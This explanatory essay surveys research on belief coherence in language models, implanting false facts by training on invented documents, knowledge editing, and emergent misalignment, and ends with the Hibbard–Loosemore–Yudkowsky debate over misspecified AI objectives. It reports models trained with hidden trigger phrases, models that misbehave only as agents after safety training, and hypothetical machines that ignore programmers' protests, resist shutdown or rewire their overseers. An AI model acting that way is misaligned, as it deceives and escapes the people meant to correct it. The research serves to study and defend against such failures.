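log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z, with b greater than 0

They estimated a and b for each request from some of the cases, then tested their predictions on others. The inferred belief accounted for roughly 60 to 90 percent of the variation in the test answers for the most capable models, and much less for the weaker ones.

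The result is less impressive if a and b can hide a contradiction. A model might always require a probability of 50 percent before it bets and 20 percent before it orders a test, whatever the instructions. Its answers would be predictable but inconsistent. Some of the weaker models did show this fault, and often required a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. The strongest model showed little of it. Smolin and Wilder also estimated the formula from two kinds of request and used it to predict the third, then did the same with the three domains. These predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for the others.

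Two further results are evidence against divided beliefs in these tasks. Adding a second hidden number barely improved the predictions for any of the nine models, though it should have helped if reports and decisions depended on different beliefs. For the best models, a single stated probability was over 90 percent as useful for prediction as all the other answers combined.

A model's degree of belief can still differ from one run to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two conversations with one model can therefore reach different conclusions from the same evidence, though each may be consistent on its own.

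### Probabilities that don't add up

Sixteen answers about one patient's kidneys are little evidence of whether a model's credences in different claims are consistent with each other. Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths reported in 2024 that language models' probability judgments were incoherent. Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues found the same incoherence in more recent models in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026).

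They used a rule that follows from the probability axioms. Suppose a model gives a patient a 50 percent chance of being physically active, a 20 percent chance of diabetes if active and a 60 percent chance if not. Its overall probability of diabetes should then be

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

If a model says an event has a probability of 0.3 but its other answers imply a different figure, its credences are incoherent, and a bookmaker could in principle make a Dutch book against it, which is a set of bets that guarantees it a loss. Yamin and colleagues tested for such mismatches on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at high and low levels of reasoning. The mismatches were typically much larger than those of a simple statistical program trained on the true probabilities, and no model was consistently best.

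The same study compared the probabilities models stated with the decisions they made. In one conversation, Yamin and colleagues asked a model how likely a patient was to have a disease. In another, they asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information about the patient, also knowing the decision would not improve a prediction of whether the patient was ill. But suppose the model gives every patient in two groups a 30 percent chance of disease, diagnoses it in only one group, and that group turns out to be ill more often. The decisions then reflect information that the stated probabilities left out.

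All 16 combinations of model and task failed the strictest form of this test. The gap was largest for Llama, where adding the decision reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15 percent on average, compared with 5 to 6 percent for the other models. Decisions usually did become more favourable to a diagnosis as the stated probability rose, with one clear exception, Llama's decisions about children with fever.

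A gap like this can arise without conflicting beliefs, because the two answers came from separate conversations and a model can reason differently in each. Two imperfect assessments of a patient usually contain more information than one, so taking the decision into account could improve the prediction even if the model was consistent within every conversation. The model might also round its credence when it states a number.

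Yamin and colleagues conclude that a model can act in line with its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are incoherent with each other. So although both studies found that stronger models' actions agree better with their words, this is not evidence that the models' credences as a whole are becoming coherent.

### Right once and right every time

Easy questions also test consistency, because a capable model should answer them correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 easy questions for *Humanity's First Exam*, in 136 groups of four similar questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each question six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, a total of 16 correct answers.

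The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but got all 16 answers right for only 86 percent of groups on average. Some of that drop is simple arithmetic, since small chances of error build up over 16 tries. The last column below shows what would happen if every try had the same independent chance of failing:

| Model | Right on a single try | All 16 right | All 16 right if errors were independent |
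|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | 1% |

The models did much better than the figures in the last column, so their errors must have been concentrated on particular questions. Kelly and colleagues found that, on average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from questions it got right only some of the time.

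Neither kind of failure requires contradictory beliefs. A model might make a stable mistake, such as always miscounting the mugs in one picture, or it might be unreliable and miscount them only sometimes. The four questions in a group can also have different correct answers, so getting one right and another wrong need not be a contradiction. About three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, which is closer to a perception error than to holding inconsistent beliefs.

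A few errors look more like real inconsistency. In 132 cases, a model made a mistake in a simple procedure on text, and in 42 of these it worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer. Most of the 132 cases involved the smallest models. In another 8 percent of all wrong answers, a model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle when the question had changed an important detail. That could happen if the wording led the model to recall the memorized puzzle and overlook what the question actually said.

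Larger models were usually more reliable than smaller ones from the same company, with some exceptions, such as Google's Gemini 4 Neon beating the more powerful Carbon. Extra reasoning also helped, raising Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 35 to 68 percent on the 16-answer measure. Across models, it helped far more with text and arithmetic than with images.

These scores probably understate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. People got 91 percent right when they tried one question from each group once, but nobody tested them on repeats.

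### Random error and the "hot mess" dispute

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. He asked one group of people to rank animals, well-known humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Entities that ranked higher on intelligence tended to rank lower on coherence. But the survey measured opinions, and an ant may seem more coherent than a person because it does fewer things and observers can more easily guess what it is trying to do.

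Sohl-Dickstein and others later looked for the pattern in AI models' mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 4. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4, so its mean squared error is also 4. Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

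Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, mostly with at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The random share of error rose with the length of a model's reasoning. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, but the pattern also held when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. As the Qwen3 models got larger, the random share fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

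The random share of a model's error can rise even as the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.02 and 0.08. The larger model has a quarter of the total error and less than half the variance, but the random share of its error is 80 percent rather than 50. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, makes a similar objection using the example of a model that is almost never wrong but whose rare errors are nearly all random. By this measure that model is highly incoherent, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. He also notes that in the Gemma 3 family, the random share fell with size on four of the five groups of questions.

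A member of the research team replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they measured, which was whether a model makes the same errors each time it tries a task. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results implied for AI safety. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments do not settle the paper's conclusion, and *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

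A more basic problem for the question of divided belief is that random variation between answers and contradictory beliefs can each occur without the other. A model with a steady credence of 0.6 in one answer and 0.4 in another might sometimes give one and sometimes the other, even though its credences are coherent. Lewis's beliefs about Princeton were contradictory, but he would have given the same answer every time someone asked him on Nassau Street which way was north.

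Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several answers to a question reduced the random part of the error, roughly in proportion to the number of answers, but left the systematic part unchanged. Combining answers would not have corrected Lewis's inconsistent beliefs, because they were not random errors. It is a fairly easy way to reduce noise when an agent can try again, but often an agent can't do so once it has acted in the world.

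### Whether useful work selects for coherence

Some AI safety researchers answered the hot mess theory with an argument about selection. Developers train models to get things done, which takes coherence as well as intelligence. A brilliant but erratic model would do badly in training and lose customers to a steadier one. Even if intelligence alone made agents less coherent, the models that developers kept and sold would tend to be coherent.

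The argument is strong for random errors, because even a low error rate per step can make a long task likely to fail. Suppose a task has 200 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes the task about 13 percent of the time. Raising the per-step rate to 99.9 percent raises the completion rate to about 82 percent. A developer who wants models to work unaided for hours therefore has a strong reason to remove small slips, or to train models to notice and correct them.

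The case that capability makes models more consistent is weaker for contradictory beliefs. Selection acts on a conflict between two beliefs only if it makes the model fail, which won't happen if no task uses both. A model could rely on one belief when it writes software and an incompatible one when it gives advice, and do well at both.

Training may also leave a division in place when the division hurts performance. Howe and Wingate's models were worse at predicting text, the very task they were trained on, because they kept separate copies. A better solution existed, but the models did not reach it in a million training steps. Larger models, or models that developers go on to train on long tasks, might reach such solutions more often.

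A direct test would look for answers that stay the same within each kind of work but conflict between them, as Lewis's did. Such conflicts are hard to find among everything a model has learned. One advantage of experiments with implanted beliefs is that the researchers choose the false claim, so they know where to look.

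## How far a flaw trained into a language model spreads

Researchers can measure how far a flaw spreads by training it into a language model and checking what else changes. In these experiments, false claims mostly affected answers on their own subject, but a bad habit sometimes changed a model's behavior almost everywhere.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *BELIEVE IT OR NOT*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, mostly in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the claims into four grades by how hard each would be to accept:

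| Grade | Example | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
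| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

They compared three ways of implanting a claim. The first was a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. The second, AlphaEdit, calculates a change to the model's weights that makes the model give a new answer about a subject, such as 450°F instead of 350°F for baking cakes. The third was to train the model on 40,000 invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents, all written as if the claim were true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

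A claim on its own doesn't specify what else would be different if it were true. If gravity followed a different law, for example, the length of the year might change too. So for each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, and implanted that description.

They then tested whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. A model that believed cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven, advise on safety in commercial bakeries, and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Prompts and invented documents both led models to use most claims in these tests, though egregious claims had less effect on practical tasks. Direct editing mostly failed. The documents were all in English, but the models gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Models therefore don't always keep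 what they learn in one language separate from the others, as Howe and Wingate's small models did with their codes.

A false claim spread further when the model learned it from varied documents. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on 40,000 paraphrases of a single description and another on varied documents. The first model answered direct questions about the claim almost as well as the second, but it was much worse at applying the claim to other tasks.

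### Arguing with the model

A model might repeat a claim without holding it firmly, so Slocum and colleagues also challenged the claims. They told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense. They asked the models to find the error in a text that contained the claim. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

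Prompted models often gave up the false claim, but models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregiously false. For instance, one model was trained to believe that Kansas voters in 2022 had passed an amendment removing abortion protections from the state constitution, by 52 to 48 percent. Voters had actually rejected it, but the model kept giving this result under questioning. When its opponent objected that such a narrow win could hardly have had such sweeping effects, the model cited high turnout in conservative rural counties, a detail from the invented training documents.

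Longer reasoning did not help much either. Slocum and colleagues tested six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason before it answers, with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The model changed sides partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. In one run, it compared both oven temperatures and described 350°F as the common advice, but still answered 450°F.

When Slocum and colleagues pointed out a fact that contradicted the claim, the models often said vaguely that the matter needed a nuanced understanding, rather as the agent with the protected false sum invented explanations to avoid giving it up. But the claims were not really protected, because many models dropped them after a simulated web search returned a detailed page with the truth. That result is as much evidence about the models' trust in web pages as about the implanted beliefs, because the original model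 was similarly willing to accept a false page.

### The inverse cube law

Slocum and colleagues trained a language model on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two objects divides the force between them by eight. In Newton's theory, it divides the force by four. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, and the claim even affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Yet when the researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it correctly said that the law was false.

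The claim conflicts with a great deal that a language model knows. For planets on circular orbits, the two laws give different relations between a planet's distance from the Sun, r, and the length of its year, T:

- Inverse square: T is proportional to r^1.5
- Inverse cube: T is proportional to r²

Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Under the true inverse square law, its year is 5.2^1.5 ≈ 12 Earth years, which is correct. Under an inverse cube law, if the Earth's year stayed the same, Jupiter's would be 5.2² ≈ 27 Earth years. A model could hold both the false law and the right figure for Jupiter as long as no task required it to derive one from the other.

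The model may have had a single, shaky belief and given it up when asked to find an error, since the request is itself evidence that there is one. But the same request rarely led models to reject the more plausible claims. The gravity model must also have kept some knowledge of the correct law, or it would have had no reason to pick out that claim as the error. Models also generally rejected the egregious claims when Slocum and colleagues showed them the true and false descriptions side by side and asked which was right.

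The model therefore behaved much like Ron, who played expert chess while giving terrible advice. It used one belief in its calculations and another in its criticism. But here the division did not make the model more competent at physics, because it used the false belief to solve problems.

### Looking inside the model

Slocum and colleagues also looked for signs of belief in the models' internal activity. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to tell true statements from false ones. The probe classified most false claims implanted by prompts or documents as true and the original facts as false. The most egregious claims were again the exception.

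A stricter test used a smaller model with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted. This time, Slocum and colleagues trained probes to separate the false facts from everything else, and tested each probe on a subject left out of its training. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

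A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the claim. The invented documents used unusually many words expressing surprise, for example, and the probes may have detected that. Tests of behaviour and of internal activity both found that more plausible falsehoods took hold better. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to a false answer accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well the claim took hold.

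### A belief with a switch

In *CAN YOU MAKE MODELS BELIEVE FALSE FACTS IN THE PROMPT?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to build one model that would believe any claim placed in a labelled slot in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, with each document's claim in the slot, then tested it on claims it had never seen. For example, if the slot said that New York City was the capital of Canada and lay in the Himalayas, they might ask the model which North American capital was the highest.

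An answer counted as belief only if it agreed with the claim and didn't cite the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model's answers met this standard 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 claims and 86 percent after training on 10,000. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and rates were lower on claims from public collections. Repeated challenges also overturned these beliefs more often than they overturned beliefs produced by training on documents about a single claim.

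This is close to a deliberately built compartment, since the slot determines which beliefs the model uses. But the separation between those beliefs depended on how the model was trained. When Sutradhar and Roger made each training step two or four times as large as in their final version, models started to assert the false claims even with no slot in the prompt.

The researchers also checked whether words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the model's internal activity while it answered. These words were prominent in the original model, but in the trained model the activity for a false claim in the slot was much like the activity for a true one. A model trained on documents about one false claim still registered other false claims as false.

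### What should change when one fact changes

Beliefs have consequences, so changing one should change some others. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues published RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests them. Suppose an edit makes a model believe that Alice's father is Carl:

| Test | Example of what should happen |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carl's children now include Alice |
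| Compositionality I | Alice's father was born wherever Carl was born |
| Compositionality II | If Tom is married to Alice, his wife's father is Carl |
| Subject aliasing | The change also holds under Alice's nickname |
| Relation specificity | Alice's own birthplace stays the same |

A sixth test checks whether adding one right answer to a question preserves the others. If an edit gives Alice a new brother, for example, the model should still name her sister when asked for her siblings.

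Cohen and colleagues found that the editing methods of the time did not change related facts consistently, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Newer methods have the same problem when they edit one fact at a time. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that learns that the United States has a new president but still names the previous president's wife as first lady. When they tested four methods on two models, the edit succeeded at least 98 percent of the time, but logical generalization was only 16.5 to 23.7 percent. In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) found much the same with three methods, all of which also scored zero on Compositionality II.

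Much higher scores are possible if a program works out the related facts and edits those as well. Dong and colleagues did this with rules such as "the first lady is the president's spouse". Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, planned the changes to a whole group of related facts together:

| Source | What the researchers edited | Logical generalization |
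|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | One fact | 16.5–23.7% |
| Park and colleagues | One fact | 18.8–25.7% |
| Dong and colleagues | The fact and what it implies | 55.6–65.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, on Llama 3 8B | The fact and related facts | 72.1%, against 63.1% for the best earlier method |

The lower rows show that an editor can store a set of facts that fit together, but the editing program had already worked out the implications, so the rows aren't evidence that the model inferred any of them. So an error planted by editing one fact usually does not spread to its logical consequences.

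Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the failures. The benchmark takes its connecting facts from an outside database. If a model places a university in a different city than the database does, it can reason correctly about where a graduate studied and still be marked wrong. Other edits have no single correct result. If an edit makes Alice Ben's sister, the father they now share could be either Ben's or Alice's.

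Edits to a language model do spread, but often to facts that should not change. Huang and colleagues tested five editing methods on GPT-J, an older model. On average, the methods updated 63 percent of the facts that should have changed, but also corrupted 65 percent of those that should have stayed the same. The damage was worse where the facts to be preserved had similar internal representations. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that an edit can spread from one fact to another because the model stores them in similar ways, whether or not the facts are logically related.

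### From insecure code to bad advice

A flaw in conduct can spread much further. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the answer contained a security hole without mentioning it. When they then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, it sometimes said that AI should enslave people or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions, where the original model gave none, and about 6 percent of the time on a wider set. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50 percent in some cases.

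Betley and colleagues found that training on secure code did not produce the effect, so coding practice alone was not the cause. Training on the same insecure code also did not produce it when the user had asked for such code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The effect seems to depend on writing insecure code for people who had not asked for it. They also trained a model to comply with harmful requests. It complied more readily than the insecure-code model but was much less likely to express hostile views unprompted, so the effect wasn't just that the model had stopped refusing.

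A group at OpenAI led by Miles Wang looked for the cause by breaking the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that tend to respond to one kind of content. One feature, which responded to text from morally dubious characters, became more active after the bad training. Strengthening it in an ordinary model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. These interventions are better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. On the group's account, the training strengthened a kind of character the model could already imitate, and that character behaved badly on every subject.

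It is still not obvious why a model would learn a whole character instead of just learning to write bad code. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues studied this with models trained to give bad medical advice. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced a general flaw, which was easier to learn and more stable than the narrow one.

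### Misconduct in some settings only

A flaw that affects many kinds of answers can still appear only under certain conditions. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The model gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1 percent of the time when it was absent, so someone who tested it without knowing the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

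Training can also confine a flaw to certain contexts without anyone intending it. In November 2025, a group at Anthropic led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became misaligned in other ways. They then gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when working as an agent.

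One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model cheated just as much but became far less misaligned elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues found something similar with false beliefs. When they trained a model on conversations in which it was told to pretend that a claim was true, it did not believe the claim in normal conversation afterwards. Labelling a document as false did not stop the model from believing its claims, unless they were egregious. With both cheating and false beliefs, the flaw stayed local when the model had a reason for its behaviour that applied only to the training.

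### Whether good traits hang together

Emergent misalignment can be read as good news. If training a model on insecure code also makes it behave cruelly, then writing safe code and being kind may be connected in the model, and training that strengthens one good trait may strengthen others. Yudkowsky called the original result possibly the best AI news of the year so far for roughly this reason. Wang's group also found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's behaviour.

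But this connection offers limited security, because a small amount of training can reverse it in either direction. The trigger phrase is a further problem, because it shows that a model can keep good conduct for some settings and bad conduct for others. Yudkowsky is also still pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that training an AI to behave well does not reliably give it the aims its developers want, and that the difference may matter only once it has more options than it had in training. If they are right, good traits could appear together in every test available today but not later. The experiments on emergent misalignment can't rule this out, because they were done on current models.

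### What happened to ability

Training a false belief into a model usually had little effect on its general ability. Sutradhar and Roger gave their models three standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. The model with the slot and the models trained on documents about a single claim all scored within noise of the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger found a fault that those tests missed. They asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including famous fictions such as Hogwarts and new ones such as the Ondari River. The model with the slot could still tell most of the real things from the fictional ones. Models trained on thousands of invented documents about a single false claim had lost much of this ability, apparently because of that training, though they could still recognize other false claims.

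Park and colleagues planted many more errors. They gave Llama 3 8B 1,000 false facts, such as that Apple developed the Chrome browser, in batches of 100. They then measured its average score on six language tests, which had been 63.4 before the edits, and the share of neighbouring facts that it still got right:

| Editing method | General score afterwards | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|
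| SUIT | 63.0 | 74% |
| AlphaEdit | 62.2 | 31% |
| MEMIT | 60.8 | 28% |
| PMET | 50.1 | 23% |
| FT-L | 6.2 | 1% |
| MEND | 0.0 | 1% |

All six methods were used to try to plant the same falsehoods, so two of the models must have collapsed because of how those methods changed their weights. The model edited with AlphaEdit lost more than two-thirds of the neighbouring facts but hardly any of its general score, so a general score can be a poor measure of the damage.

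There is less evidence about how capable a model remains after emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models that gave misaligned answers up to 40 percent of the time, while about 99 percent of their answers remained coherent, meaning clear and relevant to the question. This shows that a model can be broadly misaligned without producing nonsense. But writing a clear answer is easier than finishing a long and difficult task, so the result is little evidence of whether such a model could do the latter.

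Training models on the false claims in these experiments mostly affected their answers on the same subject, while training them on insecure code changed their behavior on subjects unrelated to programming. One reason may be that a false oven temperature is irrelevant to most questions, whereas a disposition to harm people can affect almost any answer. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers used different models, amounts of training and tests.

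Training a model on false or outdated information can also affect its behavior on unrelated subjects. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to use obsolete bird names behaved in other conversations as if it were living in the nineteenth century. In one case, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. Old bird names have almost no logical consequences for the history of technology, but an author who uses them probably lived long ago. As with the insecure code, the model imitated the kind of writer its training data suggested, even on other subjects.

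## Would a flaw in an AI's concept of value damage its model of the world?

Some writers on AI expect a flawed concept of value to damage an AI's model of the world far more than the false claims that researchers trained into language models. They argue that a machine badly mistaken about what people value would be mistaken about much else, and so would be unable to do great harm. The dispute began with an exchange about smiling faces.

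### Smiling people and smiley faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to make very intelligent machines love people. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines learned into more complex machines, which would receive a reward whenever people were happy. In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine would count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smiling person. If it did and became powerful enough, it might fill the galaxy with smiley faces the size of molecules.

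In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called it contradictory to assume that a machine could be intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple learning programs can pick up that difference.

In an email that June, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that Hibbard was measuring stupidity by distance from what the programmers wanted. He argued that a machine is its code, so it cannot reject the code when the results look silly. The programmers cannot label molecular smiley faces as mistakes while the machine is too weak to make them, and once it can, it makes so many that they far outweigh the programmers' frowns.

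In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky separates two tasks that Hibbard had treated as one. Telling two images apart is trivial, since a program can compare them pixel by pixel. Deciding which images count as smiles is much harder, because no set of examples determines the answer. Even a black-and-white image three pixels wide and three high has 2⁹ = 512 possible forms. If a programmer labels 100 of them, there are still 2⁴¹², or about 10¹²⁴, ways to sort the other 412, all of which fit the labels. A learning program has to favour some of these over others, and it may not favour the one the programmer intended.

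A perfect smile detector would not be enough either. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that classifies every human expression exactly as Hibbard would. Once it was powerful enough, it could fix people's faces into permanent smiles and then copy the faces.

In another email, Hibbard (2006) challenged people who thought that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, could make a machine intelligent but not friendly. The challenge is a good one, because if a method can learn enough about physics and strategy to control a galaxy, it is not obvious why it should fail to learn about smiles. Yudkowsky's best answer is in *AGI Ruin*, an essay he wrote for MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. When a machine has a false belief, some of its predictions fail, and training can use those failures to correct it. But an objective can match the intended one in training and differ from it elsewhere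 without causing any failed predictions, as when a machine fills the galaxy with smiley faces and correctly predicts that result.

### Loosemore's two arguments

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore developed Hibbard's complaint into a fuller argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). He discusses a machine programmed to maximize human happiness that decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. The programmers tell it that the plan results from a design error, but it carries on. Loosemore says that such a machine must follow a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", meaning that it treats its own conclusions as correct whatever the evidence against them.

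He argues that this doctrine contradicts what the machine knows:

1. A superintelligent machine knows that its reasoning can go wrong. Its abstract concepts are vague, its information goes out of date, and it has to cut its searches short.
2. The machine in the story acts as if its reasoning cannot go wrong.
3. It therefore has a contradiction at its core.
4. A contradiction at the core of a reasoning system spreads through its knowledge and eventually brings it down.
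5. So the machine could not be superintelligent.

Loosemore adds that a machine which noticed the contradiction would probably redesign itself to remove it, and would become safer as a result.

A longer version from 2015, Loosemore's *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, adds that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably ignored inconvenient evidence throughout its development. It would therefore have learned too little to become superintelligent. Loosemore has also asked why anyone would expect the machine to fail this test so badly and then pass all the others, including outwitting people who try to switch it off.

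The argument from contradiction has two weak steps. Step 4 assumes something like explosion, the principle that a contradiction implies every statement, but an agent with contradictory beliefs does not have to infer everything that follows from them. Step 3 is also doubtful, because the machine need not have contradictory beliefs. It believes that it can err, but it behaves stubbornly. Similarly, many smokers believe that smoking will harm them and smoke anyway, without also believing that it is harmless.

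The argument also applies to fewer machines than it seems to. Loosemore directs it at systems that reason by combining explicit statements, and he thinks such systems will never reach human-level intelligence. He prefers systems in which many small parts adjust to each other until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints. Today's language models are closer to this design than to the logical machines he criticized, though they don't match it exactly. If he is right about which designs can work, the contradiction he describes would arise mainly in machines too limited to be dangerous.

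The argument from the machine's history is better because it doesn't depend on any rule of logic. A general habit of ignoring evidence would stop a machine from learning, but it is less clear that the machine with the drip has ignored any evidence.

### What the smile detector knows

An early commenter on Loosemore's longer essay imagined programmers who define benevolence by a formula called B001 and tell a machine to maximize it. The machine may realize that people would have preferred a different formula, B002, but it still has no reason to switch, because switching would produce less of B001. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith cites this kind of reply by its slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care".

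Hibbard's smile detector shows how this could work. Suppose the machine has a world model that it keeps improving, and a hard-wired objective that counts smile shapes:

| What the machine sees | What its world model says | What its objective counts |
|---|---|---|
| A woman laughing at a joke | A happy person | 1 |
| A man smiling bravely at a funeral | An unhappy person | 1 |
| A woman absorbed in a good book | A happy person | 0 |
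| A molecular smiley face | A very small picture, with nobody there | 1 |

Every entry in the middle column is correct. The machine can also believe, correctly, that its designers cared about happiness, that they would be horrified by the smiley faces, and that they made a mistake when they wrote its objective. These beliefs could all be true together, so there is no contradiction that could spread, and better evidence would only make the machine more confident in them.

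The machine also has a strong reason to make molecular smiley faces, because this objective gives each one as much weight as a smiling person. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a molecular smiley face took a million atoms, that many atoms would make 7 × 10²¹ of them.

Loosemore replied that commenters who made this point were only repeating the story his essay had refuted. That reply fails because the machine accepts the programmers' protest as evidence of what they meant, but the protest gives it no reason to expect fewer smiles from the plan.

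He has a fair complaint about how people tell these stories. One passage he criticizes attributes "motivations of benevolence towards humanity" to the machine. A commenter who rejected his argument agreed that "benevolence" was the wrong word for a machine that merely maximizes happiness. A machine that really aimed at what people mean by benevolence would have to treat their protests as a sign that it was getting something wrong.

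Loosemore also argues that designers could make the machine check its plans with them. Yudkowsky had worried that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why it wouldn't first check whether the rewiring was acceptable. That depends on how the designers write the check. If the machine earns points for approval, rewiring the programmers is a good way to earn more. If a rule forbids any action that the programmers have not approved, the machine can't rewire them without asking first. Loosemore is right that a careful designer could prevent the rewiring, but a machine without such a rule could be just as intelligent.

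### Four kinds of flaw

People who say that a machine has a flawed concept of value may have quite different faults in mind. The dopamine drip could result from any of these:

| Flaw | The machine that plans the drip |
|---|---|
| A different objective | Knows that people would hate the drip, but ranks outcomes by the number of smiles |
| A false belief about what people value | Tries to give people what they value, and believes that they value the drip |
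| A missing concept | Has no concept of consent, so cannot represent what people are objecting to |
| A shared representation | Uses one flawed representation of happiness both to predict people and to rank outcomes |

Loosemore's arguments have no force against a machine with a different objective, for the reasons the smile detector illustrates.

These arguments have more force against a false belief about what people value. A machine that believes people want the drip should expect them to be pleased, but instead they are horrified and try to shut it off. If the machine can revise the belief, it will probably do so early. If the belief is protected, the machine may explain the evidence away, as the agent with the false sum did when it blamed its counting. It may conclude that people lie about what they want, which will make it bad at bargaining with them or persuading them.

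One false belief could in principle do much wider damage. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) cites the medieval philosopher Walter Burley's observation that a single false belief can overturn any true one, however unrelated. The traveller who changed her mind about her gate could in this way wrongly conclude that it wasn't raining. A sensible agent avoids this mistake by dropping what it inferred from a belief when it drops the belief itself.

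The machine may also find an explanation that limits the damage, such as that people would love the drip if they tried it but don't know this yet. With that belief, it can predict the protests just as well as it could with the truth. Even an experiment might not correct the belief, since someone already on the drip may well report being delighted. Evidence corrects a belief about what people value only where the belief changes what the machine expects to observe.

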